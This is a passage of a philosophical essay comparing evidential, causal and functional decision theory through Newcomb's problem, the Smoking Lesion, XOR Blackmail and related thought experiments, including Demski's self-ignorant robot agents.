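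This extension leads to two-boxing. Suppose a predictor can detect which way people are leaning before they choose, and predicts that they will follow their inclination. Of two hundred players, a hundred lean towards one box and a hundred towards two, and in each group all but one do what they were inclined to do. The predictor therefore puts the million in the box for everyone in the first group and nobody in the second. Of the hundred players who take one box, 99 find the million, and of the hundred who take two, 99 don't. The predictor is 99% accurate for either choice, as in the usual story.

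Now suppose that one of the players notices that she is leaning towards one box. She can infer that the million is there, whatever she goes on to do:

V(one box) = 1,000,000

V(both boxes) = 1,001,000

If she notices that she is leaning the other way, the box is empty, so she would get 0 by taking only that box and 1,000 by taking both. Either way, EDT now recommends taking both boxes, by the same margin as CDT.

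But the predictor in Newcomb's problem need not work like this. If he is also 99% accurate about players who go against their inclination, then even an agent who knows her inclination is 99% likely to find the million if she takes one box, so EDT recommends that she take one box. Eells's extension therefore has to assume that the predictor knows nothing relevant about the agent that she doesn't know herself, which seems a strange assumption for such an accurate predictor.

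The agent would also need a complete description of her own beliefs and desires, and critics have doubted that anyone has one. Simon Huttegger has since developed a version of the argument that doesn't begin with this assumption. It uses Skyrms's model of deliberation, in which an agent repeatedly revises her probabilities for her own acts. As she deliberates, she becomes increasingly confident that the state of the world does not depend on what she does.

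### Ratifiable acts

Richard Jeffrey, who gave EDT its standard form, proposed a different amendment in 1983. An agent should choose only a *ratifiable* act, which is one that still looks best on the supposition that she has decided on it. In the basic example, suppose that it is deciding to smoke that is evidence of the lesion, and that an agent may occasionally fail to do what she has decided. A decision to smoke makes the lesion 0.8 probable, and a decision to abstain makes it 0.2 probable, whatever she then does. The values are as follows:

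| | Value of smoking | Value of abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| Having decided to smoke | −793,000 | −794,000 |
| Having decided to abstain | −205,000 | −206,000 |

If she decides to smoke, smoking still looks better than abstaining. But if she decides to abstain, she will wish she were going to smoke, because her decision is already evidence that she lacks the lesion and she could enjoy a cigarette as well. So only smoking is ratifiable. Jeffrey's test holds her decision fixed by comparing the two acts within each row, whereas simple EDT compares the top left figure with the bottom right one, which assume different decisions.

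In Newcomb's problem, suppose the prediction tracks the agent's decision. If she has decided to one-box, one-boxing is worth 990,000 and two-boxing is worth 991,000. If she has decided to two-box, one-boxing is worth 10,000 and two-boxing is worth 11,000. Two-boxing is worth more in either case, so it is the only ratifiable option, and EDT again agrees with CDT.

In general, suppose that the decision screens off the act from the states K that the act cannot influence. Then the value of doing B, having decided on A, is

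V(B | decided on A) = Σ P(K | decided on A) × u(B, K)

The weights don't depend on B, so this is CDT's formula applied to the beliefs the agent would have once she had decided. But the condition fails if the predictor also foresees any slip between decision and act. An agent who decided on one box but took both would then have only a 1% chance of finding the million, so only one-boxing is ratifiable.

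In some problems, no simple act is ratifiable. Suppose that a predictor puts $100 in whichever of two boxes she expects an agent not to choose. Whichever box the agent decides on, the other then looks better. Now suppose he can also let a fair coin choose for him. The predictor can foresee that he will toss the coin but not how it will land, so she fills a box at random. Once he has decided to toss the coin, he expects $50 from either box and has no reason to change his mind, so this *mixed strategy* is ratifiable. EDT recommends it because it is better news than choosing either box outright, and CDT permits it once he expects to toss the coin.

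If agents can randomise in this way, and the odds of each prediction vary smoothly with the odds they choose, they always have at least one ratifiable option. If they have exactly one, and decisions screen off acts from states, EDT with Jeffrey's test coincides with CDT in that it recommends the only option CDT will endorse after the agent has settled on it.

EDT with Jeffrey's test and CDT can still disagree when several options are ratifiable. Suppose that a very accurate predictor puts $100 in the left box if she foresees "left" and $10 in the right box if she foresees "right", leaving the other box empty. Both choices are ratifiable. EDT with Jeffrey's test recommends left, because choosing left is better news. But a CDT agent who starts out thinking there is less than a one in eleven chance that the predictor foresaw "left" will choose right, and seeing herself do so will only confirm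 her choice.

Yudkowsky and Soares less charitably describe both Eells's and Jeffrey's proposals as ways of pushing an EDT agent's probability of one-boxing down to zero. She then cannot condition on one-boxing, so she takes both boxes. This is a worrying way to get the right answer, because it would work equally well for wrong ones. An EDT agent who is certain that she will pick up a $1 bill and leave a $100 bill behind cannot evaluate taking the $100. The criticism seems less fair to Jeffrey's test as he stated it, since the agent must suppose, for each decision in turn, that she has made it, and then compare both acts.

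### Whether complete agreement would make EDT redundant

If one of these amendments worked everywhere, EDT and CDT would agree on every problem. We could take that as a reason to do without EDT, or equally as a reason to do without CDT. CDT requires knowing what causes what, or at least having probabilities for it, whereas EDT uses only ordinary conditional probabilities. Vassend notes that defenders of EDT have tended to find causation metaphysically suspect and to want to reduce or eliminate its role. For them, complete agreement with CDT would be a success, because they would have explained, without treating causation as basic, why causal reasoning gives good advice.

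The post *What's Wrong with Evidential Decision Theory?* makes a similar defense of EDT. A farmer wants rain and knows that a wet lawn is evidence of rain, so P(rain | wet lawn) is higher than P(rain). His sprinklers would wet the lawn, but he has tried them often enough to know that rain is no more likely on days when he turns them on, so P(rain | sprinklers) is no higher than P(rain). EDT therefore doesn't recommend running the sprinklers, and the farmer can work this out without using the concept of causation.

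The post treats the Smoking Lesion in the same way. Someone who abstains because she dislikes tobacco gets good news about her health. But if the correlation is entirely due to the lesion, people who love smoking and quit to avoid cancer get cancer as often as those who continue. Abstaining *for that reason* is neither good nor bad news, so an EDT agent has no reason to do it. According to the post, this reasoning doesn't lead to two-boxing, because an accurate predictor will foresee the agent's choice whatever her reasons for it. This version of EDT therefore gives the same answers as FDT in both problems, and agrees with CDT only about smoking.

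It is less clear that it avoids causal notions. In the comments below the post, one participant describes a doctor who gives a drug mainly to his sickest patients, so more of the treated patients die even if the drug helps. To find out what the drug does, we need the death rate among patients who receive it through an arbitrary decision unconnected with their health. We could add such decisions to EDT as another kind of event, but the participant argues that the rules we'd need for them would be the rules for interventions.

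Another participant replies that a doctor following EDT prescribes correctly because he conditions on everything he has observed, including how sick each patient is. This is a good answer for the doctor, but the agent in the lesion case can't use it as it stands because she hasn't observed whether she has the lesion. She needs a statistic about people who abstain for her reasons, and in practice most of us would work it out from what we believe about the lesion's effects.

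Lewis gave a different reply to the tickle defence in his 1981 paper. He accepted that evidence and causation might never conflict for a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes knowing one's own mind. But he thought a decision theory should also cover people who are only partly rational, since they most need advice. Smoking can still be sensible or not for someone who is unsure what she wants, and if EDT recommends that she abstain, it gives her bad advice.

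Some agents cannot know in advance what they will do. Benya_Fallenstein describes an artificial agent with a "chicken rule", which makes it take any action it can prove it won't take. The agent can't predict whether it will pay money to a researcher, but it knows that the researcher will predict this correctly. It apparently pays in order to manage the news, and the tickle defence doesn't prevent this.

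A defender of EDT could accept these examples and claim only that EDT and CDT agree for agents with perfect self-knowledge. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even this is wrong. In a case they call XOR Blackmail, a woman has heard a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 worth of damage to her house. An honest and very accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true, and sends her a letter demanding $1,000 only if exactly one of the following holds:

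- She has no termites and will pay.
- She has termites and will not pay.

The letter explains all this. Once she has received it, it is certain that she has no termites if she pays and that she has them if she refuses. EDT therefore values paying at −1,000 and refusing at −1,000,000, so it recommends paying. CDT recommends refusing, since her payment can't affect the termites.

Knowing her own desires doesn't change these figures, because the correlation comes from the letter, which arrives only when her reply and the state of her house match in a certain way, and not from a hidden cause that makes some people pay and also protects their houses. Yudkowsky and Soares say that ratifiability doesn't help either. On their description of the case they are right, because the letter is true of what she actually *does*. If it were true only of what she had decided, deciding to pay would already assure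 her that she had no termites, and she would do better to keep her money. As in Newcomb's problem, Jeffrey's test gives CDT's answer only if predictions track decisions rather than acts.

### A system best left alone

Vassend offers an everyday example, since a defender of EDT might not mind a few disagreements about cases as unusual as predictors and hidden lesions. Your computer usually works but sometimes freezes. There is no repair shop nearby, and you know nothing about computers. It seems clear that you should leave it alone, because doing so won't change how well it works and any attempt to fix it will probably make it worse.

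We can represent this with a simplified system that has a hidden state, equally likely to be 1 or 2, and an adjustable part whose setting normally follows that state. The system works when the setting matches the state, which happens 90% of the time if nobody interferes. You can force the part into setting 1, force it into setting 2, or leave it alone and see a film. Forcing it into either setting stops it from following the hidden state, so the chance of a match falls to 50%.

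In EDT's terms, the natural way to state the first reason is that P(works | film) = P(works). The second is that P(works | force 1) and P(works | force 2) are both lower than P(works). These claims cannot all be true. P(works) is an average of the three conditional probabilities, weighted by how likely you are to do each thing, and an average can't equal its highest member if the lower ones have any weight. If you are 80% likely to see the film and 10% likely to force each setting, then

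P(works) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.82

Deciding to see the film raises this to 0.9. So EDT has to treat your trip to the cinema as good news about the computer, even though we wanted to say that it makes no difference. Vassend's proof doesn't require you to have probabilities for your own acts, only beliefs that are consistent with having some. (You could escape the arithmetic by being certain that you won't interfere, but on the usual definition you would then have no probability conditional on interfering to compare.)

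The methods that let EDT recommend smoking in the lesion case don't work here. They remove a misleading correlation by conditioning on something that lies between a hidden cause and the act. Nothing influences both your decision and the state of your computer, so these methods have nothing suitable to condition on. CDT has no difficulty with the two reasons. The figure of 0.9 describes the system when nobody interferes with it. Seeing a film leaves the system's graph unchanged, while forcing a setting removes the arrow that made the part follow the hidden state.

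With these numbers EDT still recommends the film, since 0.9 is more than 0.5. Vassend objects to the reasoning, because people often have no such numbers and can work out what to do only from the two reasons, which EDT cannot express together. A defender of EDT may reply that she doesn't need P(works), because she can compare the acts directly and judge that interfering is worse than not interfering. Vassend anticipates replies of this kind and objects that if evidentialists may justify their conditional probabilities in any way they like, including by causal reasoning, EDT no longer differs from CDT. This seems a serious problem for someone who hoped to explain good decisions without mentioning causes, but it is much less serious for someone who only wants a rule that gives the right verdicts and doesn't mind where the probabilities come from.

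## Whether the case can be described consistently

So far we have taken the statistics in the Smoking Lesion for granted. People with the lesion smoke more than people without it, and the agent is supposed to be one of these people. Abram Demski objects in *Smoking Lesion Steelman* that this makes the problem "ill-posed", because the story can't be true of agents who follow EDT. If EDT recommends abstaining, its followers abstain whether or not they have the lesion, and there is no correlation left for EDT to respond to. (To *steelman* a position is to construct the strongest version of it, which Demski goes on to do for this case.)

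### Where the statistics could come from

Suppose that everyone in the population follows EDT, enjoys smoking equally and knows the facts of the case. They all do the same calculation, so they all reach the same decision. If they all decide to abstain, P(lesion | smoke) is undefined, because nobody smokes. We can define it by supposing that one person in a hundred slips and does the opposite of what she decided, whether or not she has the lesion. But then the lesion is equally common among smokers and abstainers, so smoking is no longer evidence of the lesion and EDT recommends it. If they all decide to smoke, their choices are stable, but the lesion still makes no difference to who smokes.

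A population of CDT agents with identical desires wouldn't produce the statistics either, since all of them would smoke. This matters only for the argument against EDT, because CDT recommends smoking regardless of the correlation.

We could let the lesion work through desire instead, so that people who have it want to smoke and people who lack it don't. Then a population of EDT agents can show as strong a correlation as we like. But if they know what they want, the tickle defence applies and EDT recommends smoking to everyone who wants to, so the case is consistent but no longer an objection to EDT.

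A natural reply is that the statistics come from ordinary people who follow no theory, so the population in our original example is consistent. We then put one EDT agent into it and ask what she should do. We can fairly judge a theory by the advice it would give in a situation, even if people who always took that advice would seldom face it.

The agent needs probabilities that describe her, but she differs from the people in the survey. If they smoke on impulse and she decides by a calculation that would come out the same with or without the lesion, she can't infer from their habits what her own act indicates. The lesion is then equally probable for her whether she smokes or abstains, so EDT recommends smoking.

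This changes if she has a little doubt about herself. Suppose she thinks there is a 99% chance that she will do what EDT recommends and a 1% chance that she will act on impulse like everyone else. Suppose also that EDT recommends abstaining. She will then smoke with probability 0.008 if she has the lesion and 0.002 if she doesn't, so P(lesion | smoke) is 0.8, as in the original example, and P(lesion | abstain) is about 0.498. On these figures smoking is worth −793,000 and abstaining about −499,000, so EDT does recommend abstaining, as we supposed. A population of such agents would also be consistent, since nearly all of them would abstain and most of the few who smoked would have the lesion.

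So the charge of inconsistency is too strong if it means that no population containing EDT agents could fit the story. But the example works only because the agent can't tell a considered decision to smoke from an impulsive one. If she could, she would use the probability of the lesion given that she smokes *after deliberating*, which is the same as its probability given that she abstains.

### Murder Lesion

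Andy Egan's Murder Lesion, which he presented in 2007 as an objection to CDT, raises a similar difficulty for FDT. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) discusses James Joyce's version of it. A woman has a gun aimed at a despot and cares only about whether shooting will make her fellow citizens better off. If she hits him, life in the country will improve, but if she misses, he will make it much worse. One person in five has a brain lesion that strengthens their resolve but makes their hands shake. Eight in ten people with the lesion can bring themselves to shoot, and they always miss. Only one in ten people without it shoots, but they always hit. The woman is a random member of this population.

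| | Lesion | No lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Shoot | −30 | 10 |
| Don't shoot | 0 | 0 |

Two thirds of the people who shoot have the lesion, so EDT values shooting at about −17 and recommends against it. CDT starts from the prior probability of 0.2 and gets

U(shoot) = 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2

which favours shooting. But as she becomes confident that she will shoot, she also becomes more confident that she has the lesion, and once its probability passes 0.25 CDT favours holding fire. On Joyce's account she ends up undecided, with the probability of the lesion at exactly 0.25. (Levinstein and Soares say that a CDT agent will then shoot 25% of the time, however strong the correlation. This is right for a nearly perfect correlation, but with the rates in the story the figure is about 32%.)

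For FDT, the problem is how to draw the graph. The story requires an arrow from the lesion to the agent's choice. If her choice is simply the output of FDT, the arrow has to run from the lesion to that output. But the probabilities, values and graph together fix FDT's output, so a lesion can't change it. Levinstein and Soares conclude that FDT can't be the only thing that determines the act, and that the case is "underspecified" until we say how the lesion and FDT combine. They note that a causal decision theorist can accept the story as it stands if she thinks she can intervene directly on her act.

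In their own version of the case, everyone has one of two built-in algorithms. One shoots automatically with probability y, the other holds fire automatically with probability y, and otherwise both do what FDT recommends. People with the lesion have the shooting algorithm with probability x, and people without it have the other one with probability x. FDT is then in control with probability 1 − y whether or not the agent has the lesion, so its being in control is no evidence about her hands. In those cases shooting is worth 2, as in CDT's first calculation, and holding fire is worth 0. FDT's recommendation to shoot therefore adds 2 − 2y overall.

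This seems a reasonable way to apply FDT, but it doesn't fit the original statistics if everyone in the population is built like this. When FDT recommends "shoot", the rate of eight in ten requires y(1 − x) = 0.2, and the rate of one in ten requires xy = 0.9. Adding these gives y = 1.1, which is impossible for a probability. We could use a different x for people without the lesion, but y would still have to be at least 0.9. Nine in ten of those people don't shoot, so at least nine in ten of them can't be following FDT's advice.

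The rates in the story can therefore be true of a population in which FDT rarely decides anything, or in which most people don't use it. This would not trouble Levinstein and Soares. They think a decision theory should be judged only on the cases it controls, and that agents who shoot may do worse on average because of factors no theory could have changed.

### How a lesion could influence a choice

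Both cases leave unclear how the lesion affects a person who is deliberating. *Counterfactuals*, a post comparing the Smoking Lesion with Newcomb's problem, separates the link between the lesion and the brain from the link between the brain and the decision. We can easily imagine the first link failing, for instance because the hormones the lesion releases never arrive. This would contradict the story but not the laws of physics. It is much harder to imagine a person whose brain is in one state making the decision that belongs to another state. We could add something like a chip that overrules the brain, but then we seem to have a different problem. So if the lesion influences a person's decision, it presumably does so by changing how she thinks or what she wants.

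EDT already has an answer to a lesion that works through desires the agent can feel, but that answer might not apply to a lesion that affects which decision rule she uses. Arif Ahmed considered this possibility in his 2014 book on EDT and called it "absurd". He argues, in a passage Neal quotes, that any realistic lesion would also promote smoking among people who have never heard that smoking is a sign of it. CDT and EDT give those people the same advice, so a lesion that only made people favour one rule over the other would not make them more likely to smoke. A realistic lesion must therefore promote smoking in some other way.

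Neal accepts this for the version Ahmed had in mind, but thinks we can imagine one in which everybody knows the facts. In his story, everyone once believed, wrongly, that smoking was correlated with cancer and that the correlation was not causal. Everyone wanted to smoke, but wanted much more to avoid cancer. Some people smoked and others didn't. Researchers later found that by then there really was a correlation, but a randomized trial showed no effect of smoking on cancer. In interviews, smokers and abstainers showed no difference in beliefs or desires. The only remaining explanation is that something makes people both more prone to cancer and more likely to use a rule, such as CDT, that recommends smoking.

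Eells held that a hidden factor can act only through beliefs and desires, which also rules this route out. He argued that a lesion could not affect which rule a rational agent reasons by. Neal replies that this argument works only if everyone has already settled on the correct decision theory. But philosophers have disagreed about Newcomb's problem for more than fifty years, so many careful thinkers must be using the wrong theory.

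Neal thinks we should still smoke in his version. He asks us to imagine noticing that people we consider rational get cancer more often than people we consider irrational, perhaps because one gene affects both thinking and the risk of cancer. Trying to avoid cancer by doing something we thought irrational would be strange, and perhaps incoherent. He is less sure that abstainers "could have done better", since they lack the disposition to reason in what he regards as the right way.

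His story is consistent as a description of a mixed population, and I think Ahmed's argument doesn't refute it.

 

But EDT does not recommend abstaining in this case to someone who knows that she uses EDT. Suppose that of the fifty people with the lesion, forty use CDT and ten use EDT, and that of the fifty without it, ten use CDT and forty use EDT. A woman who knows that she uses EDT can work out that her chance of having the lesion is 0.2. Smoking would not change that chance, because she would still be an EDT user, so EDT recommends that she smoke. Knowing which rule she uses gives her the same sort of advance evidence about the lesion that a craving would. If everyone reasoned like this, the users of both rules would smoke, and the correlation between smoking and the lesion would vanish again.

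To avoid this, people in the story must not know which rule they use until they have acted on it. Neal stipulates that nothing informative happens before the decision, and he allows that people may follow their rules unconsciously. In his version, then, people don't know how they reason, whereas in the original they don't know what they desire.

### Robots that cannot observe their own utilities

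Levinstein and Soares prefer XOR Blackmail as a case against EDT partly because the Smoking Lesion requires ignorance on the agent's part. Demski instead builds that ignorance into the agents and works out what follows.

His agents are robots with two separate modules. The epistemic module holds the robot's beliefs. The decision module combines these beliefs with the robot's *utilities*, the numbers that represent how much it values each outcome, to calculate which act is best. The epistemic module has no information about the utilities and can't observe the calculation. The robot therefore acts on its utilities, but its only beliefs about them are those it can infer from its own acts.

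Half of the robots are smoke-lovers, for whom smoking is worth 10. For the rest, it is worth −1 because of the expense. A hunter destroys every smoke-lover, whether or not it smokes, using a list of serial numbers that no robot can see. Being destroyed is worth −100 to every robot. The robots know all of this except their own utilities.

| | The hunter destroys it | The hunter spares it |
|---|---|---|
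| Smoke-lover smokes | −90 | 10 |
| Smoke-lover abstains | −100 | 0 |
| Other robot smokes | −101 | −1 |
| Other robot abstains | −100 | 0 |

Demski also assumes that robots occasionally act at random, so that the probabilities conditional on smoking always exist. Let e be the small rate at which this makes them smoke. A smoke-lover that follows EDT then calculates

V(smoke) = 10 − 100 × P(smoke-lover | smoke)

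V(abstain) = −100 × P(smoke-lover | abstain)

If smoke-lovers smoked only at random, as the other robots do, both probabilities would be 0.5. Smoking would be worth −40 and abstaining −50, so they would start to smoke on purpose. If they always smoked, almost every smoker would be a smoke-lover and almost no abstainer would be. Smoking would be worth about −90 and abstaining about 0, so they would stop. They settle in between, at a rate of 1.5e. Smoke-lovers then make up 1.5/2.5, or 60%, of all smokers, and

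V(smoke) = 10 − 100 × 0.6 = −50

Hardly any robot smokes, so abstaining provides almost no evidence and is also worth about −50. The smoke-lovers are therefore indifferent between the two, and a little noise in their calculations can explain why a few of them smoke. The other robots value smoking at −61 and never choose it deliberately.

A smoke-lover that follows CDT uses the prior probability of 0.5 for both acts. It compares −40 with −50 and smokes. If all the robots follow CDT, every smoke-lover smokes and almost no other robot does, so the correlation is nearly perfect. The hunter destroys the smoke-lovers in either population, but the CDT smoke-lovers end up with −90, while nearly all the EDT ones end up with −100. EDT has cost them a pleasure and protected them from nothing. (Demski argues that choosing a policy in advance wouldn't help them, which matters for updateless versions of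 EDT.)

A commenter on the post worked out what happens when smoke-lovers make up some other share n of the robots. An EDT smoke-lover is indifferent when smoking raises the probability that it is a smoke-lover by exactly 0.1, because this costs it 10, the value of the pleasure. When n is below 0.9, smoke-lovers smoke at k times the random rate, where

k = 1 + 1/(9n − 10n²)

This gives 1.5 when n is 0.5, and 2.25 when n is 0.8. When n is above 0.9, the probability can't rise by 0.1 without passing 1. Smoke-lovers then smoke often enough for abstaining to become noticeably good news, and the share of them who smoke is

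p = 10 − 9/n

At n = 0.95, about 53% of them smoke. The commenter confirmed both formulas with a short simulation.

A population consisting only of EDT agents can therefore show a correlation between smoking and doom, so Demski has answered his own objection. But the correlation can only be as strong as the agents will tolerate. With the payoffs of the Smoking Lesion, that is a difference of about 0.001, so EDT agents with this design could not produce our original figures of 0.8 and 0.2.

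### Payoffs that favour EDT

If the robots' self-ignorance shows that EDT is mistaken, a similar example seems to show that CDT is mistaken too. Another commenter keeps the hunter and the two kinds of robot but changes the robots' preferences so that none of them minds being destroyed. Smoking gives a smoke-lover 10, but then makes it so ill that it loses 100, unless the hunter destroys it first. The other robots lose 100 by smoking whether or not the hunter destroys them. Abstaining is worth 0 to every robot.

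Half of the robots are smoke-lovers, so a smoke-lover that follows CDT calculates

U(smoke) = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40

and refuses. One that follows EDT reasons that no other robot would ever have a reason to smoke. If it smokes, then, it is almost certainly a smoke-lover and the hunter will destroy it before it falls ill. Smoking is worth about 10, so it smokes. It is right about all of this, and the CDT robot has missed a pleasure that would have cost it nothing.

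(EDT's advantage here depends on what the smoke-lovers already do. If some robots smoke at random, and smoke-lovers smoke no more often than the rest, smoking is no evidence of anything and EDT also gets −40. Smoke-lovers have to smoke more than nine times as often as the others before EDT recommends it.)

The two sets of payoffs show a flaw in an idea that had attracted Demski, that CDT makes up for missing self-knowledge. On this view, CDT and EDT would agree for an ideal agent that could condition on everything that influences its choice. When an agent can't do this, CDT removes the misleading correlations that the missing knowledge would have screened off. A smoke-lover that knew its own utilities would smoke in both cases, getting −90 rather than −100 in the first and 10 rather than 0 in the second. CDT matches this informed choice only in the first case. It ignores the misleading correlation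 between smoking and danger, but it also ignores the useful information that a robot that wants to smoke must be a smoke-lover.

A third participant defends CDT by retelling the second case. In a certain kingdom, some people are good and some are evil, and they don't necessarily know which they are. A magic sword guides good people to heroic deeds, which good people value at 10 and evil people at 0. If an evil person takes the sword, they itch unbearably for the rest of their life, which everyone values at −100. With one entry corrected, the payoffs are the same as before. If a good woman thinks half the population is evil, CDT gives taking the sword a negative expected value, so she leaves it alone, which seems sensible. If she feels a warm glow when she imagines doing heroic deeds and concludes that she is good, she is using evidence that the problem doesn't give her. People who really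 couldn't introspect wouldn't have that evidence.

The retelling makes CDT's caution look more reasonable, but it may do so by making us forget how everyone else chooses. If evil people reliably leave the sword alone, then anyone who takes it is good and has nothing to fear. We hesitate because we imagine a kingdom full of evil people who are confident that they are good. In the robot version no one makes that mistake, and it is sound to infer that whoever takes is good.

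The commenter who reversed the payoffs traces the trouble to the robots' arithmetic. A smoke-lover considers the possibility that it is not a smoke-lover, but it still values the outcome in that case by a smoke-lover's standards. A robot that was really uncertain of its utilities would use each set of utilities only for the possibility in which it has them. In Demski's original case this gives

value of smoking = 0.5 × (−90) + 0.5 × (−1) = −45.5

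value of abstaining = 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 0 = −50

Both kinds of robot would get these figures, so both would smoke, and their acts would not be evidence of which kind they were. With the reversed payoffs, smoking comes to −45 and abstaining to 0, so both would abstain. EDT and CDT agree in each case. On this diagnosis, when the theories disagree, it is because the utilities affect the choice through the decision module but are left out of the robots' beliefs. The robots' ignorance alone isn't enough to make the theories disagree.

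Demski agreed that a good theory should use the information in an act without treating the act as a way of controlling one's utilities, and he suggested a rule that might achieve this. For each act, the agent updates on having chosen it and then calculates how much better it is than the alternative. In the original case, a smoke-lover gains 10 by smoking and loses 10 by abstaining, so it smokes. But the commenter pointed out that the rule fails on the reversed payoffs. In that case, the gain from abstaining is 90 − 100 × P(smoke-lover | abstain), which is at least 40 when half of the robots are smoke-lovers, while the gain from smoking is only 10. Demski withdrew the claim that his rule handled both cases.

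Jeffrey's ratifiability test, which Demski mentions as similar in spirit, does better. In the original case, smoking is the only ratifiable act for a smoke-lover, since it looks better by 10 whichever act it has decided on. With the reversed payoffs, both acts are ratifiable. A smoke-lover that has decided to smoke can infer that it is a smoke-lover and still prefers to smoke, while one that has decided to abstain still thinks smoking is too risky. If it picks the ratifiable act that would be better news, it smokes. So EDT with Jeffrey's test gives the informed choice in both cases, although two cases are too few to test it well.

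### How much ignorance the disagreement needs

Demski admits that his robots are badly designed, but he thinks they fairly model one way people are ignorant of their own values, and are not an unrealistic extrapolation of the AI systems of the time. He leaves open whether other kinds of self-ignorance would have the same effect. If they wouldn't, we could avoid the problem by designing agents that know their utilities, instead of adopting CDT.

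One participant in the discussion tried to produce the disagreement with a better-designed agent. It has to decide whether to attempt a mission that is worth 100 if it succeeds and −1,000 if it fails. The chance of success looks like 50%, but for a cost of 10 the agent can run a computation that will revise it to either 1% or 99%. It would attempt the mission only in the second case, so running the computation is worth

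0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 1,000) − 10 = 34.5

Attempting the mission without the computation is worth −450, so CDT recommends doing the computation. The participant argued that an EDT agent would be tempted to skip it. Such an agent attempts the mission only after a favourable result, so seeing itself attempt the mission would be evidence that the result was favourable.

Demski replied that EDT conditions on everything the agent knows, including the fact that it hasn't yet run the computation. An attempt is then a gamble at even odds, which EDT also values at −450. The participant accepted that the example had confused acting with computing, but concluded that it was still useful as a rough indication of how badly designed an agent has to be before CDT and EDT recommend different actions. The participant thought that if an agent has access to its internal states just before it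 decides, both theories would recommend the same action, provided the causal graph is drawn properly. Demski thought this plausible but not obvious, because nobody yet has a good account of how to draw such graphs when the agent is uncertain about the results of its own calculations.

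## Whether a sensible theory must answer Newcomb's problem and the Smoking Lesion alike

The participant who doubted that TDT recommends smoking did so because he held that any sensible decision theory gives corresponding answers to Newcomb's problem and the Smoking Lesion, either one-boxing and abstaining or two-boxing and smoking. Gibbard and Harper held something close to this *parity claim*, but FDT and TDT both violate it.

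People use the claim to argue in opposite directions. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the standard defence of two-boxing starts from the Smoking Lesion. On this defence, abstaining is clearly irrational, so one-boxing is irrational too, because an agent can no more change what is in the box than she can change whether she has the lesion. The participant, who was sure that one-boxing is right, inferred that the agent in the Smoking Lesion should abstain.

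### The general scheme

He stated the claim for a general type of problem. Some earlier factor X causes an agent to choose either A or B, and it also causes either C or D. People who choose A get C, and people who choose B get D. The agent prefers A to B, but she would rather have B with D than A with C.

| | Newcomb's problem | Smoking Lesion |
|---|---|---|
| X | State of her brain and surroundings | Lesion, present or absent |
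| A | Take both boxes | Smoke |
| B | Take one box | Abstain |
| C | The opaque box is empty | She gets cancer |
| D | The opaque box holds the million | She doesn't get cancer |

We can make the Smoking Lesion match Newcomb's problem exactly, including the payoffs. Suppose that the lesion always causes cancer and nothing else does, that 99% of smokers have it, and that 99% of abstainers don't. If avoiding cancer is worth 1,000,000 and smoking is worth 1,000, smokers get 1,001,000 without the lesion and 1,000 with it, while abstainers get 1,000,000 without it and 0 with it. EDT values smoking at 11,000 and abstaining at 990,000, the same values it gives to taking two boxes and taking one. CDT prefers smoking by 1,000, just as it prefers taking two boxes.

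EDT and CDT both satisfy the parity claim because the facts they use are the same in both problems. EDT uses only the payoffs and the conditional probabilities. CDT also uses facts about what the act influences, and the act does not influence X in either problem. A theory can give non-corresponding answers only if it uses some fact that the scheme leaves out.

Another participant thought there were two such facts. In Newcomb's problem, X includes all the details of how the agent makes her decision, and it affects the money through a prediction of her choice. Neither is true of the lesion. On this view, the scheme doesn't contain enough information to determine what the agent should do. The defender of parity replied that she has to do something, and that he would choose B because he would then get B and D.

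### Correlations that the agent can explain away

The defender of parity agreed that some versions of the two problems deserve different answers, but he thought those versions were badly matched. If the lesion promotes smoking only through a desire that the agent can feel, the tickle defence applies and even EDT recommends smoking. In the matching version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor reads people's past comments on the problem and predicts that each person will do what most of their comments recommend.

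Suppose 75 of a hundred people whose comments favour one box take one box, and 75 of a hundred whose comments favour two boxes take two. A predictor who goes by these comments is then correct for 75% of the people who make each choice. Someone who knows only his record should expect 750,000 from taking one box and 251,000 from taking both, so EDT recommends one-boxing. But someone who knows his method and remembers arguing for one box can be sure the million is there, so EDT recommends that she take both.

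His opponent objected that this predictor would soon fail, because everyone would praise one-boxing and then take both boxes. That is right if everyone knows the method, but the example needs only one person with inside information. The opponent also said that for that person it would no longer be a real Newcomb problem. The defender of parity agreed and said this was his point. In a real Newcomb problem, the agent's own estimate of how likely the million is to be there has to vary with what she chooses. A real Smoking Lesion should meet the same condition.

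Neal states the condition for Newcomb's problem precisely. Let B now stand for everything the agent knows while she deliberates, and R for the predictor's accuracy. Then

P(correct | one box, B) = P(correct | both boxes, B) = R

He shows how easily a story can fail to meet this condition. In a vignette by Viger, Hefer and Viger, a philosophy graduate student appears on a game show, and the predictor has asked her only whether she is one. Her classmates have just scoffed at a contestant for taking one box. She can therefore work out before she decides that her opaque box is empty, and EDT and CDT both recommend taking both boxes. If she had just begun her studies and had no idea what philosophy students think about the problem, her choice could still be evidence of what the predictor expected.

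Applied to the lesion, the condition rules out the way in which many people imagine the case. Someone who has argued for years that one should smoke would learn nothing about her arteries by smoking, so EDT would let her. To keep the correlation in place, the defender of parity adds that the lesion has always gone with the choice to smoke, however the person reached that choice, and that everyone chooses in a psychologically normal way. (If the lesion simply overrode deliberation, an agent who noticed herself deliberating would have evidence that she didn't have it.)

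He then imagines an adviser who tells the agent to smoke. The adviser admits that she will rightly conclude afterwards that she has the lesion, but says that's just too bad, since she can't choose whether to have it. The adviser could likewise tell her to take both boxes, even though she will then rightly conclude that the million isn't there. One-boxers reject the advice to take both boxes, and he thinks they should also reject the advice to smoke.

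The strength of this argument depends on why someone takes one box. If her only reason is that people who take two can expect to end up poor, she has the same reason not to smoke, since people who smoke can expect to get cancer. But if she takes one box because the prediction depends on how she reasons, she can take one box and still smoke.

Some participants objected that a perfectly reliable lesion would leave the agent with no real choice. The defender of parity replied that a perfectly reliable predictor would too. His opponent was not convinced, arguing that a predictor who magically sees the future leaves our choices free, whereas a device that detects when we are about to decide about smoking and forces the outcome does not. This is a fair point about reliability, but the requirement that people choose normally already excludes the device.

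### The Alien Implant

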